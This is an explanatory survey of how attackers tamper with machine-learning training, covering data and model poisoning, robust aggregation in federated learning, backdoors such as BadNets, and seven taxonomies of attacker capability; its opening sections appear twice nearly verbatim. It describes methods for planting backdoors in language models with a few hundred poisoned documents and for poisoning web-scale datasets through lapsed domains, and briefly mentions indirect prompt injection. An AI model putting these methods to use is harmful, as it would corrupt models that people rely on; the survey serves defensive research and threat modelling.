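# Adversary capabilities in training-time attacks on machine learning: the axes used to classify attackers and compare defences

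## What is a training-time attack, and what does a threat model specify?

A training-time attack is deliberate interference with the data, updates, code or weights used to train a machine-learning model. The harm comes later, when people rely on the model. Researchers described the first such attacks in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and real attacks followed. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their later mail would get through, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

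### Where outsiders can touch training

In supervised training a developer starts from examples, each of which pairs an input (an email, say) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"). The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A loss function scores how wrong the model's answers are, and training is the search for weights that make the score small. Gradient descent does the searching in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, and moves the weights $w$ the opposite way:

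$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and every example in the batch affects the weights regardless of who supplied it, so an attacker can influence the model just by supplying training examples. Large language models begin with much the same procedure, called pretraining, except that nobody writes labels. The model has to predict the next piece of text, and the correct answer is the text that actually comes next.

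Outsiders can influence training data at several points. Developers of large models scrape much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who can supply data cannot always choose its labels. For example, a malware-scanning service may accept files from anyone but use antivirus engines to label them, so an attacker controls the files but not the labels. Researchers call an attack under this restriction a clean-label attack.

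A developer may also download someone else's pretrained weights and only fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which hidden behaviours planted in pretrained models survived fine-tuning and even additional safety training. Fine-tuning data has its own suppliers, often contractors or people who rate the model's answers.

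An attacker can also target the training code, which usually relies on open-source libraries. One published method, Dropout Attack, manipulates the random choices in dropout, a common training technique that switches off parts of the network at each step, to lower accuracy on classes the attacker chooses. The attacker has the most control when the developer outsources the whole training process. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes a customer who sends a dataset to an outside company and gets back a finished model. A hostile trainer can do nearly anything to that model, but it must still score well on held-back data because the customer can test it.

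Most training-time attacks are either data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data and leaves the training procedure intact. In model poisoning, the attacker directly sets the updates or parameters that enter the model.

### Federated learning and robust aggregation

Model poisoning matters most where many parties train one model together. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning as a way to train on the contents of people's phones without collecting them. Each phone is a client, and a central server coordinates the work in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at slightly different weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and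 sends those back. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the clients in the round, and $n$ is the number of examples they hold together. A client with 300 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3 in the sum. In many systems, each client sends only the change it made to the model's weights, called an update, and the server combines the updates. Either way, the server never receives the clients' data. This helps privacy but makes security harder, because the server can't check that an update came from real examples.

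If a server averages the updates its clients send, a single hostile client can control the result. Suppose five clients with equal weights each send one number, and the four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2. The fifth client can make the average −3 by sending −19.2. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single hostile participant can force any result it likes if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum. ("Byzantine" describes participants who may send anything at all.) The attacker needs to know what the others sent to hit an exact target, but it can ruin the average without that knowledge by sending a large enough number.

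Suppose the server takes the median, the middle value after sorting. With −19.2 in the list, the median is 1.0. If the fifth client sends a million instead, the median is 1.1. Nothing that client sends can move the result outside this range. As Blanchard and colleagues note, the median always lies between honest values so long as fewer than half of the numbers are corrupt. Three corrupt clients out of five can set the median to any number by all sending that number.

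A server combines updates using an aggregation rule. A robust rule, such as the median, limits the influence of outlying updates. Real updates contain one number for every parameter in the model, so Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, take the median of each coordinate separately. They also study the trimmed mean, which discards the few highest and lowest values at each coordinate and averages the rest. Both remain standard building blocks, as in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026).

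Robust rules don't remove the attacker's influence altogether. Take $m$ machines with $n$ examples each, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the machines be hostile. Yin and colleagues showed that, at least for strongly convex problems (where the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

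The term $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is ordinary sampling noise, and it shrinks as more machines join. The term $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ comes from the attacker. If the fraction of hostile machines stays the same, this term shrinks only when each machine has more data.

A defence can also introduce errors when nobody attacks. Honest updates can be skewed, with many small values and a few large ones that matter. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. A server that takes medians there moves towards the wrong solution, and adding more honest participants doesn't fix it.

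### Three goals

Attackers want different things from a corrupted model, and the literature sorts their aims into three groups.

An untargeted attack, also called an "indiscriminate" or "availability" attack, lowers a model's overall accuracy. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues designed one against spam filters by writing spam that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail. A filter that trains on such messages starts to flag ordinary mail as spam, until its owner has little reason to keep using it.

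A targeted attack changes a model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects and scans suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a trigger. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier works normally on clean images but assigns the chosen class to any image that carries the patch. The attack also requires somebody to add the trigger to an input once the model is in use.

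How easily a defender notices an attack depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor can pass an ordinary accuracy test because the test images carry no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues say that untargeted attacks usually show up in routine performance figures. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) are less sure in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of poisoning in deployed federated systems. If an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the operator may conclude that 80% is the best available. Both views seem right to me, the first for attacks that make accuracy collapse and the second for attacks that lower it slightly.

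## What is a training-time attack, and what does a threat model specify?

A training-time attack is deliberate interference with the data, updates, code or weights from which someone trains a machine-learning model. The attacker acts during training, and the harm comes later, when people rely on the model. Researchers described the first such attacks in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and real attacks followed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their later mail would get through.

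### Where outsiders can touch training

In supervised training a developer starts from examples, each of which pairs an input (an email, say) with a label ("spam" or "not spam"). The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A loss function scores how wrong the model's answers are, and training is the search for weights that make the score small. Gradient descent does the searching in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, and moves the weights $w$ the opposite way:

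$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. Every example in the batch affects the weight update, no matter who supplied it, so an attacker can influence the model just by supplying data. Pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, uses much the same procedure but needs no hand-written labels, because the model learns to predict the next piece of text and the text itself contains the answer.

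Outsiders can influence training at several points. Developers of large models scrape much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Labelling is a separate point of access, which outsiders sometimes lack. For example, a malware-scanning service may accept files from anybody but use antivirus engines to label them, so an attacker controls the files but not their labels. Researchers call an attack under that restriction a clean-label attack.

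A developer may also download weights that somebody else pretrained and only fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Vassilev and colleagues cite hidden behaviours planted in pretrained models that can survive fine-tuning and even additional safety training. Fine-tuning data has its own suppliers, often contractors or people who rate the model's answers.

An attacker can also tamper with the training code, which usually relies on open-source libraries. Dropout Attack manipulates the random choices in dropout, a common training technique that switches off parts of the network at each step, to lower performance on classes the attacker chooses. Attackers have the most control when the developer outsources training entirely. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes a customer who sends a dataset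 to an outside company and gets back a finished model. A hostile trainer in that position can do nearly anything, but the model must still score well because the customer can test it on held-back data.

Most training-time attacks are classed as either data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data and does not tamper with the training procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker directly sets the updates or parameters that enter the model.

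### Federated learning and robust aggregation

Researchers have studied model poisoning mostly where many parties train one model together. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning as a way to train on the contents of people's phones without collecting them. Each phone is a client, and a central server coordinates the work in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at slightly different weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends those back. The server then takes a weighted average:

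$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here the sum runs over the clients in the round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. A client with 300 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3. In many systems the client sends only its change to the model's weights, called an update, and the server combines these updates. Either way, the server has no access to the data. This helps protect privacy but creates a security problem, because the server can't check that an update came from real examples.

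If a server averages its clients' updates, a single hostile client can control the result. Suppose five clients with equal weights each send one number, and the four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The honest numbers add up to 4.2, so the fifth client can make the average exactly −3 by sending −19.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that a single hostile participant can force any result if the server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything.) The attacker needs to know what the others sent to hit an exact target, but can wreck the average without that knowledge by sending a large number.

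The server could instead take the median, the middle value after sorting. If the fifth client sends −19.2, the median is 1.0, and if it sends a million, the median is 1.1. No value from that client can move the median outside this range. As Blanchard and colleagues note, the median lies between honest values as long as fewer than half of the numbers are corrupt. Three corrupt clients out of five can set the median to any value by all sending the same number.

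A server combines updates using an aggregation rule. A robust rule, such as the median, limits the influence of outlying updates. Real updates contain one number for every parameter in the model, so *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes the median of each coordinate separately. It also studies the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest few values at each coordinate and averages the rest. Both rules are still in use, for instance in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026).

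Robust rules don't remove the attacker's influence altogether. Take $m$ machines with $n$ examples each, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of the machines be hostile. Yin and colleagues showed that, at least for strongly convex problems (where the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

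The term $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is ordinary sampling noise, and it shrinks as more machines join. The term $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ comes from the attacker. If the fraction of hostile machines stays the same, this term shrinks only when each machine has more data.

Defending a server by taking the median of participants' updates can also introduce error when nobody attacks. Honest updates may be lopsided, with many small values and a few large ones that matter. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. Taking medians in that case moves the model towards the wrong solution, and adding more honest participants doesn't fix it.

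### Three goals

An untargeted attack, also called an "indiscriminate" or "availability" attack, lowers a model's overall accuracy. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues designed one against spam filters, using spam that contained long runs of words found in legitimate mail. A filter that trains on these messages starts to flag legitimate mail as spam, until its owner has little reason to keep using it.

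A targeted attack changes a model's output only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects and scans suspicious files. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified.

A backdoor attack teaches a model to respond to a trigger. In BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class they choose. The trained classifier works normally on clean images but assigns the chosen class to images with the patch. The attack also requires somebody to put the trigger into an input once the model is in use.

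How easily a defender notices an attack depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor can pass an ordinary accuracy test because the test images carry no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues say that untargeted attacks usually show up in routine performance figures. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) are less sure in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a study of poisoning in deployed federated systems. If an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the operator may conclude that 80% is the best available. Both views can be right, since a collapse in accuracy is much easier to notice than a loss of a few points.

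### Attacks on a finished model

Many attacks, unlike training-time attacks, do not change the model's weights. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries the model to extract information about its training data.

The same web page can be used in a training-time or an inference-time attack. If a crawler collects the page for a training set, the attack is data poisoning. If a chatbot fetches the page while answering a question and follows instructions hidden in it, the attack is indirect prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged. A system that keeps training after release remains open to training-time attacks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours.

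### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and researchers judge an attack or a defence under those assumptions. The goal is one of the three above, often with a condition such as staying unnoticed. Knowledge covers the training data, the model and its training algorithm, and for some attacks the particular inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Capability covers what the attacker can alter, how much of it, and when. Published schemes subdivide these categories differently.

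*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a threat model that specifies the attacker's capability and goal. The attacker can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way, and wants to plant a backdoor in a language model while keeping the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. The threat model doesn't state what the attacker knows, but the main attack needed hardly any knowledge because the poisoned documents did not depend on the model.

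Results that seem to conflict often rest on different threat models. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one hostile participant can stop a server that uses plain averaging from ever converging, while Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging still converges under attack in realistic federated systems. The proof assumes that the hostile participant takes part in every round and knows what everyone else has sent, whereas the attacker in the experiments controls a tiny share of the phones, which the server seldom selects.

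Results also depend on the attacker's goal. An attacker who flips labels to ruin a classifier's overall accuracy may need to corrupt a large percentage of the training set, while Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with a few hundred documents. We can't tell from those figures which attacker was more capable, because their goals differed. This report therefore holds the goal fixed when comparing capabilities, except where a result depends on it.

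### Two example attackers

The web-page attacker can put text or images on the public web and has no other access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described how such an attacker could poison large image datasets, which their maintainers publish as lists of web addresses with captions. The attacker finds listed addresses on domains whose registration has lapsed, buys the domains and serves different images from them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker cannot change the list or its captions, but can choose domains whose images already have useful captions.

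Souly and colleagues built each poisoned text document from a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random gibberish. In their experiments, 250 of these documents made models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 did not. They put the documents directly in the training set, so the results don't show how many pages an attacker must publish for 250 to get past a developer's filters. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) describes a project that tries to poison training data by asking website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it.

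The phone attacker controls a few phones in a federated system such as Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which learns to predict the next word. An attacker who can only feed false data into the phones learns nothing about the model being trained, and influences it only through the updates that the unmodified training software computes. An attacker who breaks into the phones' operating system can send the server any update, and can read the current model whenever the server picks one of those phones. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' threat model, neither attacker has access to other users' data.

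Breaking into clients is expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the hardware at about $25 a device and argue that a realistic attacker could break into at most 0.01% of clients, or poison the data of at most 0.1%. Gboard has around a billion installations, so breaking into 0.01% of them would take 100,000 phones and $2.5 million in hardware, not including the cost of paying people to run them. Published attacks have often assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would be 250 million phones.

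## Which axes have researchers proposed, and do the schemes agree?

Comparing the web-page attacker with the phone attacker requires a list of the ways attackers can differ. Researchers have published such lists since 2006. The seven schemes below overlap a good deal, and some of their disagreements are only about vocabulary. But they also leave out different factors, some of which can determine whether an attack works.

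### Three axes from Berkeley

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes, using as its running example an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches network traffic and flags break-ins. The influence axis separates causative attacks, in which the attacker has some control over the training data, from exploratory attacks, in which the attacker only probes or studies the learner. The specificity axis runs from attacks on one chosen input to attacks that succeed if the system makes any mistake. The security-violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get a break-in past the detector, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. "Poisoning" has mostly replaced the term "causative", and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* already uses it for this line of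 work.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, kept the axes and argued that they are independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack. They illustrated the classes with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message with nearly the same words in another order. A filter that processes words individually can't distinguish the two messages, so once it has learned that the harmless one is legitimate, it lets the advertisement through.

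Only the influence axis describes what an attacker can do, and every training-time attack falls on the same side of it. The four causative classes therefore differ only in what the attacker wants. Someone who can add one email to a training set is in the same class as someone who can rewrite half of it, if they have the same goal. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues discuss what fraction of the data an attacker controls, whether the attacker can choose labels, and how routers may alter an attacker's packets in transit, but they don't make any of these an axis.

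Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), including three of the same researchers, filled in much of the missing detail in a paper that shares its title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with the NIST report. They kept the three axes, added privacy as another kind of security violation, and proposed two models of what a causative attacker can do to data.

In the insertion model, the attacker has unlimited control over a small number of examples. This suits spam, since a spammer can write any email but can't edit anyone else's. The natural measure is the number of messages the attack takes. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only by a limited amount. Huang and colleagues applied this model to a detector that learned what normal traffic looked like on Abilene, a backbone network with 54 links. Each data point recorded the traffic on every link during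 one period. An attacker can't insert an extra period into the week of data or delete other people's traffic, but can send junk that increases the recorded traffic. Here the measure is the total size of the change. When junk raised average traffic by 10%, the share of later attacks the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

Fifty emails can't be converted into 10% more traffic, so the two models can't share a single scale. Which model fits depends on the application, and so does who controls the labels. People who run a spam filter on their own mail have no reason to mislabel messages on purpose, but a web-based mail service has many users, some of whom may be spammers. Huang and colleagues also restricted attackers by class: outsiders can usually create only malicious examples, such as spam, while an insider might tamper with the benign ones.

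They divided the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the learning algorithm, the training and evaluation data, and the feature space, which is the set of properties the model takes as input (for a spam filter, which words a message contains). They generally assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The attacker's knowledge of the data varied. In the traffic study, one attacker knew nothing about the network's traffic, another could see the link where the junk traffic entered, and a third could see all links and all future traffic. No real attacker could know as much as the third, but including it shows the most damage the method could do. They also tried spreading an attack over several weeks of retraining, but they treated this as a strategy and did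 not make timing an axis.

### FAIL and the trouble with "black-box"

Many later papers summed up the attacker's knowledge in a single label, white-box or black-box. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, pointed to two papers on evasion attacks that both assumed a "black-box" attacker. In one, the attacker knew every feature the model used, while in the other, the attacker had only the raw data, before feature extraction. Keeping features secret would hinder only an attack that relies on them, so a defender can't tell from the "black-box" label whether secrecy would help.

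The labels also fit real systems badly. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector that can combine a publicly known architecture with proprietary training data. Some of its features are public, such as a program's system calls, and others are secret, such as a program's reputation score. Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes an attacker who knows all of the architecture, half of the features and none of the data.

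Their alternative, FAIL, takes its name from four dimensions: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Write an example as a list of features, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Two of the dimensions are then subsets of that list:

$$R = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}, \qquad W = \{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}$$

$R$ is the attacker's feature knowledge, and $W$ is the attacker's leverage. The algorithm dimension is the learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's. The instance dimension is the set of labelled training examples the attacker has.

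A model that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit shows why an attacker's ability to read data and ability to write it need separate entries. Suppose the model takes some features from Twitter and others from public databases of vulnerabilities. An attacker can read both sources but can write only tweets. Even posting tweets has side effects, because doing so to change how often certain words appear also changes the number of tweets, which may itself be a feature.

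Three of the four dimensions concern knowledge. The fourth, leverage, is about control and covers which features the attacker can change. Suciu and colleagues put the number of poisoned examples in a separate group of "budget constraints".

The FAIL paper also contains a questionnaire. For someone designing an experiment, it has questions such as these:

- Features: which could the defender keep secret, and could the attacker obtain their exact values?
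- Algorithms: does the attacker know the class of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters?
- Instances: does the attacker know all of the training set or part of it, and is that enough to train a good model?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker modify, and what else changes as a result?

Published attacks are also classified by whether the researchers stated the attacker's limits along each dimension and whether they tested the attack along it. The answer to the first question can be "yes", "irrelevant" or "omitted". One well-known evasion attack gets a "yes" for the algorithm dimension because the researchers stated that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model. Instances are "irrelevant" because the attack doesn't use the victim's training set, and features are "omitted" because the paper didn't discuss knowledge of them. Defences are classified by whether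 they work by keeping something secret along a dimension or by making the attacker's job harder. For one older defence, researchers assumed the training set was secret but didn't check what attackers could do with other knowledge. Suciu and colleagues got past that defence without breaking the secrecy of the training set.

FAIL's questionnaire arguably remains more useful than its four dimensions. The dimensions don't cover an attacker who edits training code or sends false updates, but its questions, whether a paper stated the attacker's limits and whether it tested them, can be asked about any axis.

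### From training data to the whole training process

By 2020 there were many more kinds of training-time attack to classify, and not all researchers sorted them by attacker. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) sorted training-only attacks largely by how the attacker makes the poison. In a feature collision attack, for instance, the attacker alters images so that the model represents them almost identically to a chosen target image. In a bilevel attack, the attacker simulates the victim's training and searches for examples that would spoil the result. This scheme is useful for building an attack or studying a technique, but less useful for comparing attackers, because people with quite different access can use the same technique.

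Goldblum and colleagues noted that an attacker in federated learning is strong in some ways and weak in others. The attacker has complete control over a device's data, labels and updates, but the device holds a small share of the training data and the attacker doesn't know what the other devices hold. A single scale from weak to strong would not capture this combination.

Cinà and colleagues built their scheme around three settings: training from scratch on outside data, fine-tuning a downloaded model on such data, and outsourced training. They define capability as the setting plus the data perturbation, meaning the fraction of the training set that the attacker manipulates, whether the labels change, and how the inputs change. This separates label-flip attacks, which change only the labels, from clean-label attacks, which change only the inputs. Data perturbation covers both the insertion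 and alteration models, since an attacker may face one limit on the number of examples and another on the change to each.

They also added whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong, a kind of knowledge that they say earlier work had not mentioned explicitly. Some attacks depend on this knowledge. For example, an attacker who poisons a model so that it misclassifies one photograph of a dog may fail with another photograph of the same dog.

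Cinà and colleagues applied the scheme to around 45 attack approaches in computer vision and found that some combinations of access and goal made little sense. For instance, a hostile outside trainer gains little by ruining a model's accuracy, because the customer's tests would expose the damage. The researchers found one exception, "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. The attacker's access and goal are therefore not independent, even if the three Berkeley axes are.

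Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote their scheme for federated learning, and it is the only one of the seven with an explicit axis for how often the attacker acts. An offline attacker poisons the compromised clients once, before training starts. An online attacker poisons them repeatedly during training and adjusts the attack each time. The scheme's only other capability axis is whether the attacker poisons data or models. Knowledge covers whether the attacker can see the shared model and whether it has every client's data or only the data on compromised clients. Combining the two capability axes with knowledge of the model gives eight combinations, and the researchers consider two of them realistic.

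Shejwalkar and colleagues hold other properties of the attacker fixed, assuming that compromised clients can exchange data and updates and that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. The share of clients that the attacker controls isn't one of their dimensions either, even though their main argument depends on it. They list it separately, with experimental settings such as the number of clients per round.

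### NIST's six capabilities

The NIST report is an attempt at standard terminology for the whole field. For predictive models, such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training examples.
- Model control: setting the model's parameters, or sending malicious updates in federated learning.
- Testing data control: altering inputs to the finished model.
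- Label limit: a restriction on the attacker's control over training labels.
- Source code control: changing the training code or a library that it uses.
- Query access: sending inputs to the model and seeing its predictions.

This is the broadest list of what an attacker might touch, and it has a separate entry for code. But five of the entries make an attacker stronger, while "label limit" makes the attacker weaker, so an attacker with more items from the list may be able to do less. Calling the entry "label control" would have avoided this problem.

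None of the six categories describes how many participants an attacker controls or whether those participants work together. The report covers federated learning and model poisoning, but it puts an attacker with one hacked phone and an attacker with 100,000 hacked phones in the same category, "model control". A supplier who plants a backdoor in a pretrained model also falls into this category, although the supplier sets every weight, while a phone's update is averaged with everyone else's.

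The report grades attackers' knowledge separately, as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues credit Suciu and colleagues with a framework for the grey-box cases, but each grade still covers knowledge of the model and the data together.

### A tuple with eight roles

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, published in June 2026, start from who the attacker is. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security.) They describe an attacker by a tuple, or ordered list, with seven entries:

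$$\text{TM} = (\text{Obj}, \text{Role}, \text{Cap}, \text{Opt}, K_M, I, K_D)$$

Obj is the attacker's objective, such as poisoning a model or working out who is in its training data. Opt records whether the attacker revises an attack in response to the model's outputs. $K_M$ is the attacker's knowledge of the model, and $I$ is the number of queries the attacker can send. $K_D$ is knowledge of the data, which is graded mainly by how much the attacker's own data overlap with the training set.

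The eight roles follow the path from raw data to a finished product. A data owner shares data, and a data provider collects and processes it into training and test sets. A code provider supplies libraries, and a model provider supplies an architecture or pretrained weights. A model trainer combines these and trains the model, which then belongs to a model owner. A service provider puts the model online, and a client uses it. Any of them can be the attacker, and one attacker can have several roles.

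Capability has only two values. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the prescribed procedure but uses any information they see, while a malicious attacker may deviate from the procedure. The distinction comes from privacy research, where a service can follow the rules and still learn more than it should. Duddu and colleagues mark every poisoner as malicious because poisoning always involves tampering. Capability therefore has the same value for all training-time attackers, as the influence axis did in 2006, and the scheme distinguishes what they can tamper with only by their role.

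The tuple has no entry for the size of the attack, so a data owner who contributes ten poisoned documents is classified the same way as one who contributes ten million. The scheme can represent coordination by combining the tuples of two attackers, but Duddu and colleagues only study collusion between a poisoner and someone who attacks the finished model, or between two attackers of the finished model. They don't examine groups of poisoners who coordinate during training, which is the usual worry in federated learning. They also use "client" differently from federated learning, to mean a customer who queries the finished model.

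### The schemes side by side

In the table, a dash means the scheme does not cover the item. "Discussed" means the researchers mention it without making it an axis, and "assumed" means they fix it at one value.

| Scheme | Data control | Update or model control | Code control | Knowledge of model | Knowledge of data | Coordination | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 and 2010 | Yes or no; amount and labels discussed | – | – | Algorithm assumed known | Discussed | – | Gradual attacks discussed |
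| Huang and colleagues | Insertion or alteration; limits by class | – | – | Algorithm and features | Degrees of knowledge | – | Multi-week attacks discussed |
| Suciu and colleagues (FAIL) | Writable features; number of examples is a constraint | – | – | Features and algorithm | Training examples | – | – |
| Cinà and colleagues | Fraction, labels and perturbation | Outsourced training | Part of outsourced training | Yes | Training and test data | – | Scratch or fine-tuning stage |
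| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Data on compromised clients | Updates from compromised clients | – | White-box or no-box | All clients' data or only compromised clients' | Assumed | Once or repeatedly |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Yes, with label limit | Yes | Yes | White, grey or black-box | In the same three grades | – | Training or deployment |
| Duddu and colleagues | Through role | Through role | Through role | Four levels, plus detail of outputs | Overlap with training set | Combined tuples | Train-time or test-time |

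The coordination column has the fewest entries, probably because the early schemes grew out of spam filtering and intrusion detection, where one learner trains on one stream of data and the number of people behind the bad examples hardly matters. Researchers working on robust aggregation have counted hostile participants from the start, because their proofs depend on the number, but the general taxonomies have adopted little of this work.

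The schemes use "capability" in at least five ways. Barreno and colleagues use it in two ways in one paper. Their influence axis "describes the capability of the attacker", but their discussion of "attacker capabilities" opens with what the attacker knows. Cinà and colleagues use it to mean the training setting and the changes to the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues use it for access to devices and frequency, NIST uses it for six kinds of control and restriction, and Duddu and colleagues use it only for whether the attacker breaks the rules. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that one attack needs "fewer capabilities" than another unless they know whose definition applies.

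Researchers also use "black-box" inconsistently. In some attacks, the attacker collects data resembling the victim's, trains a stand-in model on them, and uses it to design poisoned examples. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers generally call this a black-box attack, although it assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. The NIST report, however, lists access to similarly distributed data among the common grey-box assumptions. An attacker who can't query the model fits NIST's definition of black-box, but Duddu and colleagues have a separate grade for this, "no access", and Shejwalkar and colleagues call it "nobox". Shejwalkar and colleagues' definition of "nobox" rules out knowledge of the model's architecture, but their experiments include a version in which the attacker knows it.

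The schemes also define "white-box" differently. The attacker who breaks into phones can read the current model's weights but not other users' data. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this white-box access because they grade knowledge of the model and of the data separately. Under NIST's definitions, the same person is a grey-box attacker because white-box knowledge includes the training data. A reader comparing the labels might think the two publications describe different attackers.

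### Five axes for training-time attackers

Five axes are enough to describe training-time attackers with a given goal: access, budget, knowledge, coordination and timing. Role isn't one of them, because it combines several kinds of access and people in the same role can differ widely. The distinction between honest-but-curious and malicious attackers isn't one either, because an attacker who never tampers with anything can't carry out a training-time attack.

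Access means what the attacker can alter: training inputs, labels, updates, weights or code. Control of labels is listed as a capability that an attacker may or may not have, so that each added capability makes the attacker stronger. Access should be a separate axis because it determines which defences could work. For example, a filter that removes suspicious training examples does not stop an attacker who writes updates directly.

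Budget means how much the attacker can alter, with the unit stated. It needs to be separate from access because greater access often comes with a smaller budget. For example, someone who can feed false data to many phones may be able to break into only a few.

Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the defence and any particular inputs they want the model to get wrong. Each needs a separate entry, since a defender may be able to hide one but not another. Query access also belongs here, because querying a model in training normally gives the attacker information without changing the model. If the system learns from its conversations, as Tay did, the queries are also training data.

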